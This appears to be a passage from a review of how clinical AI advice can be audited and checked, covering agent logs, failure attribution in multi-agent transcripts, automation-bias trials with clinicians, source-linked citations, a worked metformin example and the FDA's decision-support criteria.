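| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 s | $0.002 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 s | $0.04 |
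| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 s | $0.13 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 s | $0.15 |

Decision2Care was less accurate than the two better versions of MIRA-v2. More than half of the gap came from cholecystitis, which it often coded as gallstones without inflammation. Putting another decision model into the same framework raised accuracy on cholecystitis from 77.7 to 87.8 percent, so the lack of prose may not be the cause. Decision2Care's speed is useful to an auditor because it makes dozens of re-runs practical.

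Even this agent's outputs vary slightly between runs. When researchers asked it the same treatment questions again with unchanged records, the probabilities changed by 0.012 on average. Of 3,875 decisions in favour of a treatment, 73 (1.9 percent) crossed the 0.5 threshold. If the log includes the probability, a reviewer can at least see that a decision at 0.51 was close.

### Removing test results

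Bao and colleagues tested which results the diagnoses depended on by removing one kind of result from each finished chart and having the model choose the diagnosis again.

| Removed from the chart | Cases that had it | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase, all diseases | 152 | −9.9 points |
| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 points |

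Lipase and amylase are enzymes that leak into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed, and guidelines use them to diagnose pancreatitis. When their results were removed, the agent lost a net 20 of the 37 pancreatitis diagnoses. Removing any other kind of result from those 37 charts made no difference. Across all diseases, removing routine blood tests, the examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

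This is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation beside the diagnosis. Over all 152 cases the net loss was only 15 correct diagnoses, so in the 115 patients with other diseases, removing the enzyme results must have corrected about five more diagnoses than it made wrong. A test that the agent is right to rely on for one disease can lead it to misdiagnose another.

The experiment covers only the last step, because the model received a finished chart with a gap in it and could not order another test. Routine blood tests may also have affected which scan the agent ordered, although removing them at the last step changed little.

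### Four confident errors

After each work-up, Decision2Care also estimates the probability that its diagnosis is correct. Bao and colleagues flagged every case with an estimate below 0.70 for review by a clinician. In the run they examined most closely, 71 of the 546 diagnoses were wrong, and 67 of those were flagged. Of the 269 diagnoses that were not flagged, 265 were correct (98.5 percent).

The threshold produced a long review list of 277 cases, 210 of which were correct. The signal is still useful, because the list included 67 of the 71 errors, while flagging the same number of cases at random would have caught about 36. It worked about as well as checking whether five MIRA-v2 runs agreed. Confidence also fell when the evidence got worse. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, accuracy dropped to 22.2 percent, but the agent kept only 4.2 percent of cases,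 and about one in six of those was wrong.

A hospital using this threshold would not have reviewed the remaining four errors. In each case, confidence rose from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 when one imaging report arrived. The researchers then removed the reports from that type of scan and had the model diagnose each patient again.

| Recorded diagnosis | Agent's diagnosis | Diagnosis without the report |
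|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Acute cholecystitis | Still wrong |
| Cholecystitis | Gallstones without cholecystitis | Correct |
| Cholecystitis | Blocked bile duct | Correct |
| Cholecystitis | Blood in the abdominal cavity | Correct |

In the last three cases, the change shows that the agent's error depended on the imaging, but not that the radiologist was wrong or that the agent misread the report. Leaving out the imaging would not fix the problem, since the agent would make many more mistakes without ultrasound or CT. The correct answer in all three cases was cholecystitis, the second most common disease in the test set, so the agent may have guessed a common disease once the contrary evidence was gone.

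In the pancreatitis case, the ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that wording as its diagnosis without ordering any laboratory tests. When the researchers added the patient's lipase result to the chart, the diagnosis was still wrong, but the agent's confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to flag the case. A reviewer who looked only for the report that misled the agent would overlook the missing blood test.

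In the case of abdominal bleeding, the agent may not have made a meaningful error. The CT scan took place the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder, and the report described bleeding after the operation. The agent coded the bleeding, while the hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to surgery. The study treats the recorded diagnosis as correct, even though it can include information that arrived later. Only someone who reads the log can see that the two answers describe different stages of the same illness.

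### What the Decision2Care log leaves out

The log connects a diagnosis to the patient's results but contains no citations to the literature, so a doctor who doubts the weight given to a result has to look elsewhere for evidence. DeepRare attaches references but does not show how much each finding mattered. A system could add graph edges to the saved record and remove them one at a time in the same way, but Bao and colleagues did not test this.

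Decision2Care chooses from fixed lists, so it can't order an invented test. It also can't choose options the developers left out, and the log has no entries for them. The list of final diagnoses is long, since it comes from the US coding system, but treatments come from 42 categories of medicine and 100 groups of procedures.

The test also used old records, so the agent could see only results that the hospital's doctors had obtained, and a re-run cannot supply any others. A report existed for 72 percent of the CT scans the agent requested but only 15 percent of the MRI scans.

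Decision2Care also estimates a patient's risk of death. Bao and colleagues asked three intensive care doctors to review the logs of 72 of these predictions, chosen so that 33 were wrong about survival at 90 days. The doctors saw the records the agent had read, the order in which it read them and its probabilities, but not what happened to the patient. They rated the prediction at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews (84 percent). Even if all 34 unfavourable ratings went to wrong predictions, the doctors would have rated wrong predictions at least defensible in 65 of 99 reviews.

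This is partly as it should be, because a sensible estimate of survival can turn out wrong. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the three doctors had made the same mistake. But it also means that the log of a wrong prediction can pass a competent review.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Most agents write text, and a team of them can leave a transcript of dozens of messages with no probabilities. Researchers have tested whether people or language models can find the mistake that caused a failure from such a transcript. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were general questions that often required web searches, not medical cases.

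One study defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the failures, or almost half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The best automatic methods correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of failures and the exact step in 14.2 percent.

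Newer methods do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to find the decisive step from the internal signals of a language model that reads the transcript. The table compares the program with GPT-5.6 Luna, which examined each transcript one step at a time. It shows the percentage of failures for which each method identified the exact step.

| Test set | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
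|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | 16.4 | 32.0 | 45.4 |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | 5.8 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.5 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9 | 15.9 | 27.0 |
| Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 25.7 | 63.6 | 91.4 |

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the highest overall accuracy, 72.3 percent for identifying the agent at fault and 50.0 percent for identifying the step, in its own tests and after a filter had removed irrelevant steps. The test set-ups differ too much to rank the methods closely. The ReCast comparison omits the strongest current models, which might do better. Even the best of these methods misses the exact step in about half of natural failures. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, found that many predictions on the hand-designed team's transcripts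 were more than 30 steps away from the labelled error.

The 91.4 percent in the last row is for errors that researchers inserted into otherwise normal runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between inserted and natural errors with a much simpler method, which compares the words and letter sequences in each step. The method found 90.9 percent of the inserted errors but only 27.1 percent of the natural ones in TraceElephant. The wording of inserted errors may make them easier to detect. The transcripts that contain them are also shorter, averaging about 6 steps compared with 27, and there are far more of them to train on. A hospital that tests its audit software by planting errors could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work.

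Better organisation of the log has so far reduced token use more than it has improved accuracy. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces backwards through handovers and repeated details, such as a number that appears in two agents' messages. In its main tests, it was only 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the most accurate competing method, but it used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens.

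Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to this approach because a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite earlier work in which failures to verify results were also common in successful runs. They propose restoring the system to its state just before the suspected mistake, correcting only that mistake, and letting the run continue. For the metformin patient, an auditor would put the lost condition back into one agent's message and check whether the advice changed. If it didn't, the condition had been lost, but its loss did not determine the advice.

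The sender of a message also affects whether a model corrects a false claim in it. In one experiment, the correction rate was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the researchers presented the claim as coming from a user or a tool than when the identical words appeared as the model's own thought. A log that merges all messages into one text would hide this influence.

### False agreement in medical teams

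Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of analysis to medicine in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They collected 3,600 logs from six multi-agent systems that answer medical questions, some with images, and derived ten types of failure from a sample of the logs. A language-model auditor, MedAgentAudit, then checked for each type in 14,400 cases while the agents worked.

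| Type of failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| A "specialist" adds no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| The final answer follows an agent's title instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| The system contradicts itself between rounds | 18.5% |
| An agent states a fact that isn't in the case | 16.6% |
| Agents give incompatible reasons for the same answer | 5.5% |
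| A wrong majority overrules a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one case, an agent looking at a pathology image chose the correct option but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents accepted the mistake, and the team ended with a unanimous wrong answer. In another case, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging a cancer. The agent that summarised the discussion described the conflict as a difference in terminology, so a doctor who saw only the summary would have had no reason to look further.

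Zhu and colleagues trace many serious errors to handovers between agents. When one agent's claim enters another agent's instructions, its origin becomes harder to see, and later agents respond to the discussion instead of the original case. This is a good reason to attach a source to each claim in a message as well as to the final advice.

The percentages describe how the systems behaved, including in cases that ended with the right answer. They don't measure how often preventing a failure would have changed the answer. Repetition occurs almost everywhere, so it doesn't help identify wrong answers. Medical experts confirmed only 152 of 200 failures that the auditor had reported, and found 6 that it had missed among 200 cases it had passed. The six systems did not retrieve documents or use tools, so a team of agents that queries a graph may fail in other ways.

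### One agent or a team?

A team of agents produces more messages to store than a single agent does, and a condition can disappear in more places. Better advice could justify this, but the evidence that teams give better advice is mixed. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with a simulated team on four patients whose illnesses called for conflicting treatments. One patient needed urgent lung surgery two months after receiving a coronary stent. Stopping his anti-clotting drugs could let a clot block the stent, but continuing them could cause bleeding.

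The single agent played a general practitioner who set goals, looked for conflicts and wrote a plan. In the team version, the general practitioner could pass conflicts to specialist agents, who debated for up to five rounds. If the specialists still disagreed, a mediator proposed a compromise. The researchers tested both versions with four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and scored the plans against solutions prepared by clinicians. They concluded that the single agent did as well as the team. The best plans met all the clinical goals but left out some recommended actions, and some models added unnecessary drugs that created new conflicts.

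Four patients are too few to show that the two designs are equal, and the models are now well out of date. But Zhu and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared six teams with single models. Teams helped in some combinations of model and question set, and often scored lower where the single model was already strong. A single agent is easier to audit, which favors using one until a team shows a clear gain on the task in question.

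### Comparing the reasoning with a graph

Developers can also look for errors by comparing a model's written reasoning with a knowledge graph. Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, built a visual debugging tool for this purpose with advice from five developers, who told them that they often lacked the medical knowledge to judge a model's reasoning. The tool turns the reasoning into a path of medical concepts and builds a reference path through a graph from the question and its correct answer. It then marks three kinds of difference:

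- **Missing errors:** the model leaves out a concept needed to reach the right diagnosis or rule out another.
- **Relation errors:** it connects two concepts in a medically invalid way.
- **Branch errors:** it moves into a group of concepts from which it can't reach the right diagnosis.

The tool was used on 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. It groups similar errors, so a developer can see whether a model makes the same invalid connection in many cases without reading the cases one at a time. Case studies and expert feedback suggest that developers find this useful.

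The tool needs the correct answer to build its reference path, so it suits a review of known failures but can't check advice for a new patient. It also shows only where the written reasoning departs from the graph, and that reasoning may not have produced the answer. The graph may also be wrong, and an over-broad edge like the metformin one could lead the tool to mark sound reasoning as an error.

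## Studies of clinicians who use and check source-linked advice

A complete log and accurate citations won't protect a patient if the doctor accepts wrong advice without looking at them. Studies of clinicians measure stated trust, correct acceptance and correct rejection. Stated trust is what clinicians report in a questionnaire. Correct acceptance means that a clinician who was wrong changes to the system's right answer. Correct rejection means that a clinician who was right keeps that answer when the system is wrong. A system can increase stated trust and correct acceptance while making correct rejection less common.

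### Ten clinicians and a graph of two diseases

Researchers at the University of West London tested how clinicians use a language model that answers from a medical knowledge graph in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The study concerns pseudohypoparathyroidism, a rare disorder in which the body resists a hormone that regulates calcium. The disorder can cause seizures, so doctors sometimes mistake it for epilepsy. The researchers built a graph of 252 edges about the two diseases by hand, and GPT-4o mini answered questions from those edges.

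Ten medical professionals took part, nine of them with one to three years' experience. An interviewer played the patient in three cases. Two were forms of the rare disorder, and the third was severe malaria, which the graph did not cover. The participants worked through all three cases without the tool and then repeated them with it.

| Case | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
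| Typical form of the disorder | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Atypical form | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Severe malaria | 4 of 10 | Three tried the tool, which had no information |

These counts include participants who named the disorder without its exact subtype. The improvement is hard to interpret because all participants had already seen the cases, and the graph covered only two diseases, so it could hardly suggest any other. Participants were also 135.5 seconds faster on average with the tool, but this could be because they were repeating a case.

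Six of the ten reported mostly or completely trusting the tool. Two became slightly more confident about the malaria case after using it, although it had given them no useful information. The study could not measure whether participants would reject wrong advice, because the tool gave none in the 20 attempts at the rare cases. The paper describes the interface as a box for questions and a space for answers, and mentions no source links.

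In the malaria case, seven participants felt confident enough to skip the tool, but only four of the ten had diagnosed malaria. At least three confident participants were therefore wrong, so a clinician who checks only when in doubt will miss some errors.

The researchers also put ten test questions to the tool without clinicians. The tool was instructed to use only the edges it had retrieved, but one entirely correct answer had no support in those edges, and a clinician would have had no way of noticing the lack of support.

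### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated mammograms correctly.

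| Radiologists' experience | Suggested rating correct | Suggested rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with 20 residents, also found that more training was strongly protective.

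Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect physicians from flawed advice. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious errors added. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, and that the group with flawed advice did significantly worse.

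That comparison doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice, because the other group received good advice. In a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, which is a good reason to make the evidence easy to check.

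A warning that AI advice may be wrong can improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained a serious error in three of the cases. Half of the physicians, the treatment group, also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other kinds of language model. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

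The score covers all six cases, so the gain could have come from correctly accepting advice more often, correctly rejecting it more often, or both. The errors were planted and may have been easier to spot than natural ones, as planted errors in agents' transcripts are. If all the models make the same mistake about metformin, the light will be green when it should be red.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of physicians without PreA. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

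### What physicians did when they saw the sources

None of those trials tested advice with links to its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using an agent called CORA. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, judges whether it has found enough, and searches again if not, then answers and lists the passages it used. It does not query a knowledge graph, but a doctor using it faces the same task of comparing an answer with its source.

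Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, in which the relevant sentences were highlighted. They marked each passage as supporting the answer or not, and either kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the source titles so that a famous textbook would not sway the physicians.

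Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The researchers then looked at the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
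| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one of its citations looked convincing, but almost never did so where none looked convincing.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that visible citations can replace scrutiny instead of encouraging it. The result is a serious warning, but it doesn't establish that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the experiment had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer plausible may have read the passages more generously. The 23 and 25 decisions are few, and the confidence interval for the 34.8 percent runs from 17 to 53 percent.

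An outdated source, like the old metformin label, can fully support wrong advice, and a physician who judged that it supported the advice would have read it correctly. This contradicts the paper's further argument that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer.

Physicians in this study rejected correct advice more often (61 times) than they gave way to wrong advice (17 times). The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 percent), so physicians with CORA's help did worse than CORA alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar gap. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, that study found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model performed well alone.

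In the same counts, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where the physician saw no support in the citation and one side was right. This suggests that an unconvincing citation is a reason to look further before rejecting the advice. The proportion would be different for a less accurate system or for one used on harder questions. The test included only questions for which CORA classified its evidence as sufficient, which were less than half of the original collection.

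### Explanations without sources

Many systems also show their reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group had no help, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice as either a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases with images, which gave 2,020 assessments.

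Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its brief diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses gave no clear benefit. The next table shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4's first or only diagnosis.

| Format | Correct diagnosis, sound explanation | Correct diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
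|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief diagnosis. They also followed 94 percent of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, so the faulty reasoning evidently did not deter them, although they may have already known the answer.

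Part of the benefit may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a brief diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. However, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

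The result for lists is a concern for systems like DeepRare, which also presents five diagnoses. A list may look complete and discourage a doctor from considering a sixth. However, the formats were not wrong about exactly the same cases, so the difference between 80 and 30 percent may overstate the effect.

### How often clinicians open sources, and how long it takes

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* describes a survey in which 77 percent of clinicians said they verify AI output, mostly by consulting trusted databases or following source links. But 73 percent were somewhat or very confident that they could recognise a valid answer without an outside source. The survey relied on self-reports, and Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, one such database.

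Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had the usual record for every patient, and for some patients they also had a language-model summary that ended with references to the original notes. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5 percent of the questions.

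The physicians relied on the summary alone for 82.7 percent of questions about heart procedures but only 27.6 percent of those about contraindications to ACE inhibitors. They may have been sensibly cautious about contraindications, or the summaries may have had less information on that subject. Relying on the summary did not reduce accuracy (88.0 percent, compared with 86.4 percent from the record). But nobody had planted errors in the summaries, so this doesn't show how many errors the physicians would have caught.

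Physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with access to a summary and 10.30 minutes without it, a difference that chance could explain. One physician suggested showing each reference when the reader hovers over it, so that readers don't have to scroll to the end.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a more convenient design in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*. Clicking on any sentence of a summary opens the original note and highlights the closest matching sentence. In a test with 46 clinicians and medical students, the design scored 86 out of 100 for usability, and participants said it saved time and made the summary easier to trust. The researchers didn't measure how long participants took to check the summaries or whether they detected errors. The software chooses the source sentence by similarity of meaning, so it can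 highlight a sentence that is about the right subject but doesn't support the summary.

Interface design seems to affect how many sources people open. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) compared an interface that unfolds the evidence behind an answer step by step with a more ordinary one with a chatbot for questions about the papers. Participants, who were not clinicians, opened a median of two papers with the ordinary interface and more with the new one. Most current products are closer to the ordinary kind. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems and concludes that many designs present references as static decoration.

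Ahmed and colleagues estimate that finding a paper from its author and year, and confirming that it supports the claim, takes 2 to 5 minutes. At that rate, checking the 33 or so citations in a typical OpenEvidence answer would take between one and almost three hours. A program can look up a PubMed number in under 10 seconds, but this only identifies the paper and doesn't show whether it supports the claim.

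Checking is faster when the passage is already on the screen. Chanda and colleagues allowed physicians 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, which left less than two minutes to give their own answer to each question and rate up to five passages. Verbatim quotations beside each claim are also meant to make checking faster. None of these studies recorded how often doctors open sources while treating patients, which would be the most useful figure.

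### Better oversight or unearned credibility?

Visible sources let doctors compare advice with the evidence for it. In the CORA study, physicians who checked the citations and found no support kept 23 of 25 correct answers. People also defer more to advice that is hard to check, so a link to the exact passage should help them resist bad advice.

However, a citation can persuade people who don't read it. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. The participants were not experts, and people who say they trust advice may not follow it. But citations alone would not justify such trust. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, answers with citations were no more accurate than those without.

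Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible reasons for that result. The online sources may be outdated or outside medical consensus, the model may answer mainly from its training, or it may write the answer first and then look for matching sources. Reading the cited page would not reliably reveal any of these problems.

An experiment could separate the two cases by giving doctors the same wrong advice in four versions:

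- without a source
- with a source that contradicts it
- with a source on the same subject that doesn't settle the question
- with a source that really does state the wrong claim

Other doctors would see correct advice with similar variations, to check whether a design simply makes people reject everything. If doctors rejected wrong advice more often when the source contradicted it than when there was no source, and no less often when the source was merely on the same subject, the result would support showing sources. If a source on the same subject made doctors reject wrong advice less often than no source did, the result would support the sceptics.

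Both effects could be real, in which case it would matter which kind of bad citation is more common. In HEG-TKG's audit, the cited abstracts rarely contradicted the claim, but almost half of the sample shared only its subject. If that pattern is typical, doctors will often see citations that look right at a glance and seldom see one that reveals an error.

The evidence so far supports showing sources, but not trusting advice more just because it has them. A link should increase trust in the advice only after someone has read the linked passage.

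### A checking procedure

The following procedure applies these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but each step addresses an error found in at least one of the studies or audits. The example patient has an eGFR of 38 and has taken metformin for ten years. The system advises "stop metformin, contraindicated in chronic kidney disease" and links to the US label.

1. **Confirm the patient's data.** Is the eGFR of 38 recent, and which equation did the laboratory use? Does the patient still take the tablets? If the system started from a wrong chart entry, the literature can't correct it.
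2. **Identify the claim on which the decision turns.** Here it is that metformin is contraindicated at this level of kidney function. The answer may also explain how the kidneys clear the drug, but checking that sentence would not help with the decision.
3. **Read the supporting passage.** Open the label's section on kidney impairment instead of relying on the edge or the title. The question is whether the passage establishes the claim or only shares its subject.
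4. **Compare thresholds and exclusions.** The label's contraindication begins below 30, and the patient is at 38. Its advice against starting the drug doesn't apply to someone who already takes it. The advice to stop is therefore firmer than its source.
5. **Look for contrary or newer guidance.** Check that the label is the current version and see whether local guidance differs. The British guideline, for instance, limits the dose at this level.
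6. **Ask what finding would change the advice.** An eGFR below 30 would, and so would a scan with contrast dye planned for this week.

The system's advice to stop fails at the fourth step. For this patient, the recommendation is to weigh the benefit and risk of continuing, review the dose and keep monitoring kidney function.

The fifth step matters most when the passage seems to support the advice, because that is when physicians in the CORA study gave up correct answers. It also requires some judgement about the source. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* recommends tools that cite their sources but leaves the physician responsible for assessing the quality of those sources. If the third step finds no support, the advice may still be right, and a better source may exist.

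Software can do part of every step.

| Step | What software can do | What needs clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data | Fetch the latest result with its date and equation | Whether the result reflects the patient's condition today |
| Deciding claim | List the claims with their sources | Which claim would change the treatment |
| Supporting passage | Open the passage and confirm that a quotation is exact | Whether it supports the whole claim |
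| Thresholds | Compare 38 with 30 and 45 | Whether an exclusion applies that the chart doesn't record |
| Other guidance | Find newer versions, retractions and opposing evidence | Which guidance to follow when sources conflict |
| Changed findings | Run the case again with a different value | Which changes are likely in this patient |

Software can also look for missing information, which the supporting passage will not reveal. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags sentences in a patient's record that a summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors, found 60.3 percent of the important omissions with the flags and 50.4 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 17.7 percent of the flags pointed to a true omission, although the clinicians' own selections were no more precise. Such a tool could draw attention to the contrast scan, but a doctor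 would have to dismiss many false alarms.

### When there is no time

A doctor with one minute can still do the most useful part of the check, which is to compare the patient's value with the threshold in the source. For the metformin patient, a value of 38 against a threshold of 30 is enough to show that the advice to stop needs another look. Prescribers should choose what to check by how much harm an error would do, because the malaria case shows that confidence is a poor guide.

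If the doctor cannot check the source, they should treat the advice as unverified, however many links it has. A decision that can safely wait should wait until the doctor or a pharmacist has read the source. For example, a question about metformin for a patient with a stable eGFR of 38 does not usually need an immediate answer. In an emergency, the doctor should follow the local protocol or ask a colleague, and check the advice afterwards.

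If nobody read the source before the decision, the doctor should record that. Otherwise, an auditor who finds the link in the log may assume that someone checked the source.

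## Laws and standards: what must be reviewable and what must be recorded

In the United States, the FDA does not regulate decision support software as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that doctors can check its recommendations. The European Union will require logs and human oversight for most medical AI, even when doctors can easily check the advice.

### The US test for decision support

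Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
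3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion requires that the developer intend the software to let doctors review the basis for its advice. It does not require proof that doctors do so. Exempt software also does not need FDA clearance, so the agency does not test whether its advice is right.

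The criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is non-binding. The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. It corrects a 6 January version, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the 6 January version without seeking public comment.

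The 2026 revision relaxed the third criterion. Software that gives one specific directive still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Urgency now counts mainly under the fourth criterion, because a doctor who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

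To meet the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends that developers give the doctor four kinds of information:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the input data the software needs, and their required quality
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values

Sources should carry a date or version, and the most important information should come first to avoid overloading the reader. Developers may choose another approach if it also enables review. None of the recommendations calls for a stored log of the case.

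### A graph agent under the test

A system advises "stop metformin" for the patient with an eGFR of 38 who has used the drug for ten years. This system meets the first criterion because a single laboratory result counts as medical information, not as a signal.

The second may be hard to meet. According to the FDA guidance, medical information includes studies, guidelines and other material that someone has verified as accurate and as "not omitting material information". The edge *metformin, contraindicated in, chronic kidney disease* omits the threshold, which is clearly material. Several of the guidance's examples of exempt software also depend on the current version of a drug's label, so an edge extracted from the 2015 label would be a poor basis for an exemption. The guidance has no example of a knowledge graph, and a lawyer could argue either way.

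Under the third criterion, the wording of the advice affects whether it is exempt. A notice that a drug is contraindicated in a disease can be exempt, as in the guidance's example of a warning against certain beta blockers in asthma. "Stop metformin" is a treatment directive, and the FDA's leniency towards single recommendations wouldn't cover it, because continuing at a lower dose may also be appropriate. The system would have a better case for exemption if it listed continuing, reducing the dose and stopping as options.

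Two examples in the guidance show what the fourth criterion requires of sources. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's data match their criteria and reports missing inputs. Software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies fails because the doctor can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. An agent that displays only the name of a graph edge would probably fail too. It would be much more likely to pass if it opened the label at the relevant passage and showed the patient's value of 38 beside the threshold of 30.

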